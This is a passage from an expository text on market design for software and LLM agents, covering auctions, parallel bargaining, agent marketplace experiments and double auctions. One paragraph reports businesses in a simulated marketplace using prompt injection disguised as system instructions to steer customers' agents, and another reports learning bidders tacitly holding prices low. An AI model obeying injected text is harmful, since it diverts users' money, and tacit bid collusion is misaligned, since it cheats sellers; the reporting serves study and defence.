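| What the buyer learns | Every seller's offers | Every seller's bid | The losers' costs, but not the winner's | Only the winner's price |
| Terms other than price | Either side can propose them | The buyer asks and sellers answer once | Fixed in advance, or scored by a published rule | Fixed in advance, or scored by a published rule |
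| What sellers must trust the buyer to do | Confirm deals promptly | Choose fairly among the bids | Use no fake bidders | Honour the first acceptance |

### What one more bidder is worth

The best-known argument for auctions is that competition is worth more than bargaining skill. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, compared an ideal bargainer with a seller who cannot bargain at all but has one more bidder. Suppose that an item is worth nothing to its seller, and that the only buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The seller's best plan is to name one price and refuse to move. A price of p sells with probability (100 − p)/100, so it earns on average

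p × (100 − p)/100

The best price is 50, which earns 25 on average. A second seller has two such buyers and runs an English auction with no reserve price. The auction price is the lower of the buyers' two values, which averages 33.3.

To show that the extra bidder is the better option in this comparison in general, Bulow and Klemperer used marginal revenue, an idea from monopoly theory. A seller that lowers its price slightly to reach buyers with value v gains their custom but earns less from everyone who would have paid more. In the example, the marginal revenue is 2v − 100, which is negative for buyers with values below 50. A seller's average revenue from an auction equals the winner's average marginal revenue.

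The seller with one buyer sells only when the buyer's marginal revenue is positive, so it earns the average of the larger of that marginal revenue and 0. The seller with two buyers earns the average of the larger of their two marginal revenues. The second buyer's marginal revenue averages 0, because a price of 0 would always sell the item and bring in nothing. Replacing the fixed 0 with this varying figure can only help, since the seller benefits when it is high and can fall back on the first buyer when it is low.

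The same argument works with more buyers. With two buyers, setting the best reserve price raises average revenue from 33.3 to 41.7, but adding a third bidder instead raises it to 50. The argument also applies to a purchaser, with the roles reversed. If a buyer who values the good at 100 faces sellers whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best possible final offer to one seller gains the buyer 25 on average, and a reverse auction between two sellers gains 33.3.

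The theorem assumes that bidders are alike, care only about average profit and have independent information, and that marginal revenue rises with value. When bidders' information is related, the result still holds against the standard selling methods. Bidders must also be serious, meaning they value the item at least as much as the seller does. In the example, the auction loses its advantage if the second bidder has less than a 75% chance of being serious. The seriousness condition can easily fail with software agents, because adding a name to a list of invited bidders takes almost no effort, and a delivery firm with no van in the area adds no competition.

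To earn 25, the ideal bargainer in the theorem must also be able to walk away from a buyer who offers 40, even though refusing brings it nothing. Few real agents can do this. A buyer who expects the seller to come back with a lower price will wait for it.

Bulow and Klemperer conclude that a seller should not accept a high price from one bidder in return for shutting out the rest. In 1993 the film company Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, knowing that QVC also wanted to bid. The agreement gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought the company. QVC objected that an auction would have served the shareholders better, and the Delaware courts agreed.

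### The same sellers, by auction and by haggling

The theorem compares an auction with talks that include one fewer bidder, but an agent that already has a list of sellers must choose between auctioning the job among them and bargaining with them all. Thomas and Wilson (2002), in *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, tested this choice in an experiment with 64 students in 16 groups. Each group had one buyer, who valued the good at 6 experimental dollars, and either two or four sellers with private costs between 0 and 6.

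In the auctions, each seller made one secret offer, and the lowest offer won at that price. In the negotiations, the sellers made opening offers and then had up to four minutes to lower them while the buyer sent them text messages. Sellers could not see one another's offers, and the buyer could lie about them.

| First 12 rounds | Average price in auctions | Average price in negotiations |
|---|---|---|
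| Two sellers | 3.10 | 3.69 |
| Four sellers | 1.87 | 1.88 |

With four sellers, haggling and auctioning gave the same price. With two, the buyer paid 19% more by haggling than by auction, and the gap was widest when one seller's cost was very low. In that case the other seller soon could not cut its price any further, so the buyer could get more concessions from the low-cost seller only by inventing rival offers. Adding two sellers saved the buyer far more than switching to an auction did, which fits Bulow and Klemperer's argument.

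Groups of two sellers that began with negotiations charged an average of 4.01 in the next 16 auctions, compared with 3.01 for groups that began with auctions. Thomas and Wilson suggest that the first format shapes how people compete in later ones, but with only four groups in each condition, they could not rule out that the difference arose because some groups had tougher sellers.

In both formats the price depended on the lowest cost and hardly at all on the second-lowest, which would have set the price in an English auction. A seller who cannot check the buyer's claims has to decide how low to go without knowing whether its offer is already the lowest, just as it does with a sealed bid. In a later experiment, Thomas and Wilson let the buyer prove its best offer. Prices were lower than in second-price auctions, because sellers with low costs tended to open below the second-lowest cost. They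 were still higher than in the two earlier formats, because a seller who knows what offer it has to beat need not go much lower. The buyer therefore gained nothing from being able to prove its claims.

The goods in those experiments were identical. *Horizontal Product Differentiation in Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations* (Thomas and Wilson, 2014) found that buyers gained the same from either format when the sellers' products differed. For a buying agent with several comparable sellers, these results favour the contract net, which gets a similar price with fewer messages.

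### When the job is not settled in advance

An auction works best when everyone is bidding for the same thing. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, studied contracts for private, non-residential buildings in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Government bodies buying similar work usually have to invite open bids, but these private owners awarded almost half of their contracts by negotiation, and did so more often for complex projects. The study suggests that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is unfinished or few bidders are available. Auctions may also stop a builder from suggesting design improvements to the owner before the contract is signed.

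The data show which method owners chose, but not what the same building would have cost under the other method. An owner may also negotiate for its own reasons, such as a long relationship with one builder. The argument about lost advice is still plausible. Suppose, for example, that the buyer in the delivery job asks for delivery by nine in the morning. Delivering at eleven would save one seller 15 and cost the buyer 5 in inconvenience. In an auction for the nine o'clock job, nobody can suggest the change, so the two sides miss a joint gain of 10. In a bargaining thread, the seller can propose it and they can share the gain.

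Nguyen and Jennings gave similar reasons for preferring parallel threads to reverse auctions. In most reverse auctions the buyer can only choose among the sellers' proposals, while in a thread it can make counter-offers that show the seller which packages it would prefer. The buyer can also adapt its strategy to each seller and use a deal in one thread to seek better terms in the others. It can stop as soon as it has a good deal, whereas an auction with no deadline may run for an unknown time and one with a fixed deadline gives no result until the deadline.

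The argument about time is weaker for auctions between programs. A Dutch auction ends at the first acceptance, and without human bidders it can finish in seconds. A published scoring rule also handles several terms at once, if the buyer knows which terms matter and is willing to reveal how much each one matters. Counter-offers have the clearest advantage when the buyer does not know what the sellers could offer. Nguyen and Jennings's experiments varied the fees for breaking deals and the buyer's patience, so they do not measure how large any of these advantages is over an auction.

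### When preparing a bid costs money

Inviting more bidders also wastes money if each must spend some to find out what the job is worth to it. A delivery firm has to plan a new route before it can bid, and an LLM agent has to pay for computing. In a simultaneous auction, every bidder pays this cost, though only one wins. *When Should Sellers Use Auctions?* (Roberts and Sweeting, 2012) studies a seller who approaches buyers one at a time instead.

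Each buyer starts with a rough idea of its value, called a signal, and decides whether to pay the entry cost, which reveals its exact value and lets it bid. A newcomer and the current leader bid against each other until one drops out. If the newcomer wins, it can raise its bid again to discourage later buyers from entering. In an example by Roberts and Sweeting, four buyers take turns and entry costs 1.

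| Buyer | Signal | Lowest signal at which it enters | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | Enters and bids 69.3 |
| Second | 50.5 | 69.4 | 75.4 | Stays out |
| Third | 114.9 | 61.7 | 116.0 | Beats the first at 80 and raises its bid to 87.1 |
| Fourth | 114.0 | 107.0 | 100.0 | Enters and drops out at 100 |

The third buyer wins and pays 100. The fourth buyer inferred from the third's bid of 87.1 that the third's value was high, so it needed a signal of at least 107 to make entry worthwhile. The second buyer saved the entry cost by staying out, and would have lost anyway.

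Roberts and Sweeting estimated the model from 887 US Forest Service timber auctions, in which buyers inspect a tract before bidding. Inspecting cost about $2.05 per thousand board feet, or 2% to 3% of the price. They calculated that in a typical sale, with four sawmills and four logging companies, approaching buyers in turn would raise revenue by 1.8%, from $71.25 to $72.54 per thousand board feet. Setting the best reserve price in an ordinary auction would add only 0.2%. The gain from approaching buyers in turn rose to 3.9% with an inspection cost of $3.72. It disappeared with a cost of $0.39, because almost every buyer entered under either method.

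These figures come from simulations with the estimated model, since the Forest Service did not try the sequential method. The result also depends on buyers knowing something about their values before they pay to enter. In a 2009 model by Bulow and Klemperer, buyers knew nothing about their own values until they entered. An early bidder with a fairly high value could deter everyone else, including buyers with higher values, and the seller usually earned more from a simultaneous auction. A timber seller can give buyers a useful first estimate by publishing a survey of the tract, but an agent that announces an unusual task with a vague description may be closer to the situation in the 2009 model.

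Dealing with bidders one at a time also takes longer. Roberts and Sweeting estimate that a large timber sale run this way could take just under two months. Software agents that need a second or two to prepare a bid would lose much less time.

### Whether bidders can trust the auctioneer

Bidders in a sealed second-price auction should bid their true values, but only if they believe the auctioneer will follow the rules. Suppose the buyer at 100 runs such an auction in reverse. The seller at 60 bids 60 and should receive 70, the second-lowest bid. But the buyer can claim that someone else bid 61 and pay 61 instead. The seller cannot tell that this is a lie, because a bid of 61 was possible. An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer his full postal bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

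Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following its rules. They assume the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately and can make any change that no single bidder would detect. The first-price sealed-bid auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by misreporting the other bids. The English auction is also credible if it has the optimal reserve price, because the auctioneer then gains nothing from placing shill bids.

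Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises revenue can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being sealed, strategy-proof and credible. A first-price auction is sealed and credible, but bidders have to guess how far below their own values to bid. An English auction is strategy-proof and credible, but takes many steps. A second-price auction is sealed and strategy-proof, but bidders have to trust the auctioneer. The proof covers auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution.

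The result also assumes that bidders know the auctioneer's own value for the item. If the seller at 60 auctioned its delivery to the four buyers, it would normally keep that cost private. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that when the auctioneer's value is private, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible and a Dutch auction may not be, while the English auction can still work. This is a strong reason for an agent that deals with strangers and keeps its reservation price secret to accept the extra messages of an English auction.

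In a single-round contract net, the manager pays the winner its own bid, so it has no second price to misreport. But it can call for another round and falsely claim that a rival has offered less, and bidders who expect this won't offer their best price in the first round. In parallel bargaining, the buyer makes no promise about how it will use rival offers, so sellers learn to discount what it tells them. A designer who wants a fast, strategy-proof auction can have it run by an outside party that both sides trust, or require the auctioneer to publish the bids afterwards in a form that bidders can check against their own.

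### Bidders that learn to keep prices down

The arguments for auctions all assume that bidders compete. Programs that learn by trial and error may stop competing, and how often they do depends on the auction format. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz, 2022) describes repeated auctions between simple programs that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each possible bid earns and mostly picks the bid with the highest estimate. Their bids approached the competitive level in second-price auctions but settled well below it in first-price auctions, although the programs exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to cooperate.

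A bidding program learns different things from winning a first-price auction and a second-price auction. Suppose the item is worth 100 to both bidders and one of them bids 30. In a first-price auction, the other earns 69 by bidding 31 and only 10 by bidding 90, so it learns to stay just above its rival. The two can therefore drift back to low bids together after random experiments. In a second-price auction, both winning bids earn 70, so the program has no reason to lower a bid of 90, and its rival can no longer win at a low price.

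Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that first-price auctions became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, because each program could then work out what it would have earned with other bids. Google introduced this kind of feedback when it moved its advertising auctions to the first-price format.

Later work suggests that the danger arises in fewer situations than the first simulations implied. In 2023 Martin Bichler and colleagues tested several common learning algorithms and found no systematic departure from competitive bidding. Q-learning programs still kept bids low with some settings, but not when they faced a different algorithm.

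A contract net pays the winner its own bid, so a manager who buys repeatedly from the same few learning contractors faces the first-price auction problem in reverse, and prices settle too high. The manager could switch to a reverse clock auction or tell every loser what price would have won. When people are behind the bids, however, publishing results can help a bidding ring catch members who break its agreement.

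## Many buyers and sellers in private negotiations

When there are several parties on both sides and no auctioneer, each agent runs its own negotiation threads. The buyer at 100 bargains with four sellers, while each of those sellers bargains with four buyers. *A Survey on One-To-Many Negotiation* describes one-to-many negotiation as often occurring naturally in such a market, so the strategies for parallel bargaining still apply. But how far a seller will concede now depends on talks the buyer cannot see.

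### Two buyers and two sellers

When the buyer at 100 had the sellers at 60 and 70 to itself, it paid 70, because the seller at 70 would have accepted almost anything above its cost. Now that seller can also deal with the buyer at 85, and an even split with that buyer would bring it 77.5. If it refuses less than that from the buyer at 100, that buyer's outside option falls from 30 to 22.5, and its price with the seller at 60 rises from 70 to 77.5. The buyer at 100 may notice only that both sellers have become firmer, without ever learning that it has a rival.

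One deal can also change every other negotiation. Suppose the buyer at 85 moves quickly and signs with the seller at 60 for 72. The buyer at 100 and the seller at 70 can then deal only with each other, and an even split gives a price of 85, so the same delivery sells at two different prices even though nobody miscalculated.

If the buyer at 100 has not yet signed, it and the seller at 60 would both prefer to trade with each other at any price between 72 and 85. The seller could break its deal, pay a fee of 4, sell for 80 and be 4 better off. The buyer at 85 would then have to bargain with the seller at 70. All four parties still trade, so the total surplus stays at 55 and the switch only moves money between them.

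Other early deals do waste surplus. With buyers at 100 and 75 and sellers at 60 and 80, the best result is a single deal between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60, worth 40. If the buyer at 75 reaches the seller at 60 first, the buyer at 100 can only trade with the seller at 80. The two deals are then worth 15 and 20, a total of 35.

In the full delivery market, the best result is two deals worth 55 in total. The worst set of deals, if every pair splits its surplus evenly, is this one:

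| Buyer | Seller | Price | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 60 | 62.5 | 5 |
| 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 5 |
| 85 | 80 | 82.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 90 | 95 | 10 |

All eight parties gain, so none has a reason to refuse its deal unless it knows of a better one. Yet the total gain is only 25 out of a possible 55, and prices for the same job range from 62.5 to 95.

### Factories that bargain with one another

Since 2019, ANAC has included the Supply Chain Management League, a contest set in a market of this kind. Each entrant writes an agent that manages a simulated factory and has to buy and sell through simultaneous private negotiations, with no central market (ANAC, *Supply Chain Management League*, 2026). The league has two tracks, and *Supply Chain Management League (OneShot)* (Mohammed, Greenwald and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the simpler one.

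Factories in the OneShot track form two layers. Every day, each factory in the first layer receives a contract to buy raw material, which it turns into an intermediate product and tries to sell to the second layer. Each factory in the second layer receives a contract to supply finished goods and needs the intermediate product to make them. A simulation might last 100 days, with 20 rounds of alternating offers a day. An offer states a quantity and a unit price, and every agreement is binding immediately. A factory pays a disposal cost for material it cannot use and a penalty for goods it promised but cannot deliver.

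The unit price can take only two neighbouring whole-number values, which the simulator derives from past prices. Profit therefore depends mostly on quantities. Suppose a factory has 10 units to sell to three customers, each of which accepts any offer with probability 0.8. With invented costs of 22 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit it fails to deliver, a single round of offers has these results:

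| Offer to each customer | Total on offer | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 and 3 | 10 | 44.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 32.8 |
| 6 | 18 | 49.1 |

The factory should offer one and a half times as many units as it has. In a real game it can hold some units back for later rounds, but by then its customers may have bought elsewhere. The customers may also ask for more than they need, for the same reason, so the probability that they accept an offer depends on how everyone else handles the problem.

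The talks are private, but a public bulletin board shows average past prices, the total quantity and average price of each day's outside contracts, and periodic reports on every factory's finances. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), agents know their partners' names and can learn about those partners during a simulation, but the organisers reset every agent before the next simulation.

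The leading OneShot agents scored almost the same in the final results from ANAC (2025). Three entrants shared first place with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896, and the 2024 winner, listed without a rank, scored 1.0915. The gaps were wider in the Standard track, where agents also have to plan production and delivery dates. AS0 won with 1.009, ahead of XenoSotaAgent with 0.960.

ANAC announced the 2026 winners in Bremen in August. The live rankings in ANAC (2026), which cover the season's practice tournaments and not the official final, show the same pattern. The top 16 OneShot agents scored within 5% of one another, from 10,056 to 10,575 points, while the organisers' default agent scored 5,952. Rchan and AlmostEqualAgent, two of the joint winners from 2025, ranked third and fifth. In the Standard track, HorizonAwareAgent led with 8,798 points, and the sixteenth agent was 13% behind.

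The OneShot rules nearly fix the price, so an agent that spreads its quantities sensibly has little left to gain. This probably explains much of the closeness of the scores, and it makes them a poor measure of haggling skill. ANAC also publishes the code of past entrants, so newcomers can start from the best existing agents.

### Customers, restaurants and the first offer

Agents in the factory league know every possible partner in advance. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, simulated a market in which LLM agents also have to find their partners. Each customer had an agent that could search, write to businesses, receive order proposals and pay for one. Other agents represented the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

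Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. Bansal and colleagues set the value V of a suitable order at twice the average price of the items, and measured the customer's gain as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If the dishes usually cost 20 together, a customer who pays 18 at a suitable restaurant gains 22, and one who pays 18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses 18.

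With an ordinary text search, agents running leading models, all since superseded, did better than picking either a random business or the cheapest one from those that sold the right items. When the agents received the three best matches directly, those using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Finding suitable businesses was therefore a bigger obstacle for these two models than communicating with those businesses.

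In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with 100 results, most models wrote to only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to all of them, but contacting more businesses did not bring better outcomes.

Part of the reason is that agents rarely waited to compare offers. Across models, they chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Even GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, which came closest to comparing offers, chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business's place in the search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer lists lead agents to negotiate with unsuitable businesses, which makes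 a poor early proposal more likely.

Taking the first offer does not hurt the customer if the competing offers are identical, as the businesses were in the test of list position. It does hurt the customer when a better offer arrives later. In that case a business gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its price. The simulation did not show whether businesses would start competing on speed, because its agents did not learn from one sale to the next.

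Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, invented satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, here text that looked like system instructions and ordered the customer's agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the business that used it. Fake awards and invented popularity also won extra payments from the two small models.

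### Scores in larger markets

Buyers and sellers in AgenticPay, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues present in *From Chats to Markets*, bargain over several terms at once. A rental contract, for example, covers the rent, the length of the lease and the utilities. The 160 tasks cover four kinds of business and range from one buyer and one seller to several on each side. Let r_b and r_s be the buyer's and seller's gains, each divided by the largest joint surplus that any pair in the market could create. A deal in round t then scores

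0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 320 × r_b × r_s)

If the buyer at 100 and the seller at 60 agree on 80 in the first round, each gains half of the maximum and the deal scores 100. At a price of 70, the deal scores 80. If the same buyer deals with the seller at 80 for 90 while the seller at 60 is available, the score is only 40. They split the full 20 available to them evenly, but the rule divides their gains by the 40 available with the cheaper seller. Failing to agree within 20 rounds scores about −2.6.

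| Model | Fall in larger markets | Score with one buyer and one seller | Score in larger markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.7 | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.7 | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 11.5 | 31.5 | 20.0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 36.4 | 30.7 |

Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores do not show what current agents can do. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are also only about as large as the variation in their overall scores between repeated runs, so larger markets may not hurt them at all.

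The score also counts some results of healthy competition as failures. A buyer with a limit of 100 who plays sellers with limits of 60 and 70 against each other should pay 70, but that price scores 20 points less than an even split. Part of the average fall may therefore come from lopsided prices rather than bad bargaining. Lopsided prices don't fully explain Gemini's fall, because Liu and colleagues also found that the share of the possible surplus its deals created, however the parties divided it, fell from 0.58 to 0.52.

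The models usually reached agreement, with none failing in more than 8.2% of tasks. But on average their contracts created at most two-thirds of the possible surplus, mostly because the agents did not find trades such as a longer lease for a lower rent. Removing the private scratchpad where the agent guessed its opponent's limits and tactics lowered Qwen's score by 3.5 points in one-to-one talks and by 5.7 in larger markets, where there are more opponents to track.

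When several sellers are present in AgenticPay, the buyer's agent has to pick one to address in each turn. AgenticPay therefore does not test fully parallel bargaining, and its larger markets mainly test how well the agent chooses partners.

### Agents trading for real people

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each volunteer then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents acted in random order, posting offers and bargaining in ordinary language in a shared Slack channel, and nobody could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers then exchanged the goods.

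Anthropic also ran three other copies of the market but did not carry out their deals. In two of the four copies, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Volunteers with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

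People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and Opus users rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 volunteers who had each model once in the two mixed copies, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Volunteers who told their agents to bargain hard also set higher asking prices, and once Anthropic adjusted for this, the instruction had no significant effect on prices.

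The volunteers were colleagues spending the company's money, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive, so the gap between models could be larger among strangers. The agents worked from interviews of less than ten minutes, and one bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. Offers appeared in a shared channel, so rival buyers could bid openly. In a copy of the market where Opus was selling a lab-grown ruby, several buyers bid the price up to $65. When Haiku was selling it, it asked for $40 and settled for $35.

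### Finding, comparing and waiting

A market operator can improve private bargaining without setting prices. The restaurant experiments suggest improving search first. Customers did better with a short list of suitable partners than with a long list of possible ones, and a search service that checked prices and extras itself would also give sellers fewer chances to describe their offers falsely. Publishing recent prices also helps. If the buyer willing to pay 100 could see that a delivery had just sold for 72, it would be slower to accept 85.

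The next improvement is to make agents compare offers before accepting one. Suppose the buyer at 100 receives a quote from each of the four sellers, halfway between that seller's cost and 100, and the quotes arrive in random order.

| Offers the buyer waits for | Average price of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 |
| 2 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 80.0 |

A buyer who waits for a second offer gets more than half of the possible saving. An operator could make buyers wait by holding all proposals for a fixed period and delivering them together, which would also remove the reward for answering first. The period should be short, because a seller with other customers may leave during the wait.

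If deals bind at different times, a poor match can form early even when agents compare offers. In 1981 the economists Vincent Crawford and Elsie Marie Knoer analysed a rule for matching firms and workers that addresses this problem. Under this rule, each buyer in the delivery market would bid to one seller at a time. Each seller provisionally holds the best bid that covers its cost and rejects the rest. A rejected buyer raises its bid or tries another seller, and no deal binds until every buyer has stopped bidding.

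All four buyers would start with the seller at 60. The buyer at 65 drops out when that seller's price passes 65, and when it reaches 70, some of the others turn to the seller at 70. Three buyers then compete for two sellers until the price passes 75 and the buyer at 75 drops out. The buyers at 100 and 85 pay about 75 each, the sellers at 80 and 90 sell nothing, and the trades produce the full surplus of 55.

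The rule works through private messages, but it needs many of them, and every seller must keep a van free until the bidding stops. Parties in a hurry will be tempted to sign early, and doing so brings back the original problem. A central market that clears all bids and asks together can find the same trades in one step.

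## Clearing many bids and asks together: the periodic double auction

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, sellers submit asks, and a rule determines who trades and at what price. Many exchanges trade continuously, but in a periodic double auction a central program collects offers for a set time and then clears them together. The eight parties in the delivery market need many rounds of bidding to find the best trades under Crawford and Knoer's rule, while in a periodic double auction each party sends one sealed offer.

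### The clearing algorithm

The program sorts the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest. It matches them in order as long as the bid is at least as high as the ask, then sets one price for all the matched pairs.

| Rank | Bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | Trade, surplus 40 |
| 2 | 85 | 70 | Trade, surplus 15 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 | No trade |
| 4 | 65 | 90 | No trade |

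The two trades produce the full surplus of 55. Any price from 75 to 80 clears the market, because below 75 the buyer at 75 would also want to buy, and above 80 the seller at 80 would also want to sell. The midpoint is 77.5.

The program can also find this range without matching anyone. In a single list of all eight offers, the fourth-highest is 80 and the fifth-highest is 75. At any price between them, two bids and two asks are above the price and the other two asks are below it, so two buyers and two sellers want to trade. For any number of traders, the program counts down as many offers as there are sellers, and the range lies between that offer and the next one down.

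The k-double auction sets the price a fixed fraction k of the way up the range. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* also uses a k-double auction, but its range runs from the highest matched ask to the lowest matched bid, here 70 to 85. With k at 0.5, this also gives a price of 77.5. With k at 0.9, the price is 83.5, and the seller asking 80 cannot trade even though it would accept that price.

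### Why traders shade their offers

Suppose the program always sets the price at the midpoint of the range. If the buyer at 85 bids 76 instead, the range shrinks to 75–76, the price falls to 75.5, and the buyer saves 2. If the seller at 70 asks 79 instead, the range becomes 79–80 and the seller earns 2 more. But if both do this, the bid of 76 is below the ask of 79, so their trade fails and the market loses 15. Because the offers are sealed, neither trader can see the other's in time to change its own.

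A designer can remove one side's incentive to misreport. In the buyer's bid double auction, the price is always the top of the range, which is 80 in this example. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, point out that a seller who trades can then never affect the price, so its best ask is its true cost. Buyers still shade their bids. If the price is set at the bottom of the range instead, buyers do best to bid their true values and sellers shade their asks.

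Wurman, Walsh and Wellman (1998), in *Flexible double auctions for electronic commerce*, found that auctions of this kind can induce truthful offers from buyers or from sellers, but not from both, and only when each trader deals in a single unit. Suppose the price is the bottom of the range and one firm wants two deliveries, worth 85 and 75 to it. If the firm bids both values, its losing bid of 75 sets the price, but if it leaves that bid out, the price drops to 70 and it saves 5 on the delivery it gets.

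### One buyer and one seller

Shading does the most damage when there is only one trader on each side. In 1983 Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*. The buyer and seller submit sealed offers, and if the bid is at least the ask, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose each knows only its own figure and that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the offers are

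bid = (2/3)v + 8.3

ask = (2/3)c + 25

where v is the buyer's value and c the seller's cost. To see why the buyer stops there, suppose it raises its bid b by 1. It now also trades with sellers whose asks lie just above b, and earns v − b from each of them. But it pays 0.5 more to every seller it would have traded with anyway, whose asks run from 25 up to b. The two effects balance when v − b = (b − 25)/2, which gives the formula for the bid.

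Trade happens only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. The buyer at 100 bids 75 and the seller at 60 asks 65, so they trade at 70. The buyer at 85 bids 65 and the seller at 70 asks 71.7, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 15. Across all possible values and costs, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the pair still realises 84% of the possible surplus.

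Other equilibria do worse. Both sides might, for example, insist on a price of 50 and otherwise refuse to trade, which realises 75%.

### Why no rule gets every trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no change of rules can close this gap entirely. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller whose figures are private and independent, and whose possible figures overlap, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. No mechanism can then have all four of these properties:

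- It is efficient, so the parties trade whenever the value exceeds the cost.
- It is voluntary, so neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- It is truthful, so each does best by reporting its real figure if the other does.
- It needs no subsidy from outside.

An auction that makes honest bidding the best strategy for both sides can run a deficit. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. As in a second-price auction, the buyer should pay the lowest bid at which it would still have won, which is 60. By the same reasoning, the seller should receive the highest ask at which it would still have sold, which is 100. The seller receives 40 more than the buyer pays, so someone else must supply the difference.

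No cheaper payment rule works because, as in the revenue equivalence theorem, a buyer's expected profit must rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. If buyers' values and sellers' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every worthwhile trade happens, a buyer with value v trades with probability v/100, so its expected profit is at least v²/200. That averages 16.7 over all buyers, and sellers must also average at least 16.7. But trade creates only 16.7 on average, so an outsider must add at least 16.7.

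The theorem covers haggling as well as sealed offers. Suppose some bargaining procedure always led to efficient trade, even though both sides exaggerated. A program could ask both sides for their real figures and do the exaggerating for them. Neither side would gain by lying, since the program would play its best strategy for it, so both could tell the truth and trade would still be efficient, which the theorem rules out. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this equivalence, called the revelation principle, to show that with evenly spread figures no procedure beats the 84% that Chatterjee and Samuelson's traders reach.

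A designer therefore has to sacrifice something. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the choices, including an outside subsidy, compulsory participation and the loss of some trades. Another option is a posted price, which is truthful but misses every worthwhile trade in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both above or both below it. The paper mistakenly lists posted-price bargaining as efficient and lacking only truthfulness, but by the revelation principle, allowing traders to lie does not restore efficiency. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a posted price can be set to lose at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

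Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also depends on its assumptions. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 80 and the seller's cost is below it, they can always trade at 80. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade can also be possible when the amount people will pay for a good depends on how much money they have. Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed that it does not.

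A marketplace operator that seeks its own profit increases the loss. When values and costs are evenly spread, Myerson and Satterthwaite's most profitable broker allows a trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 50. It charges the buyer the seller's cost plus 50 and pays the seller the buyer's value minus 50. With a value of 100 and a cost of 40, the buyer pays 90, the seller receives 50, and the broker keeps 40. On average, this realises half of the possible surplus, and the broker keeps half of the realised amount.

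### Giving up one trade to get honest offers

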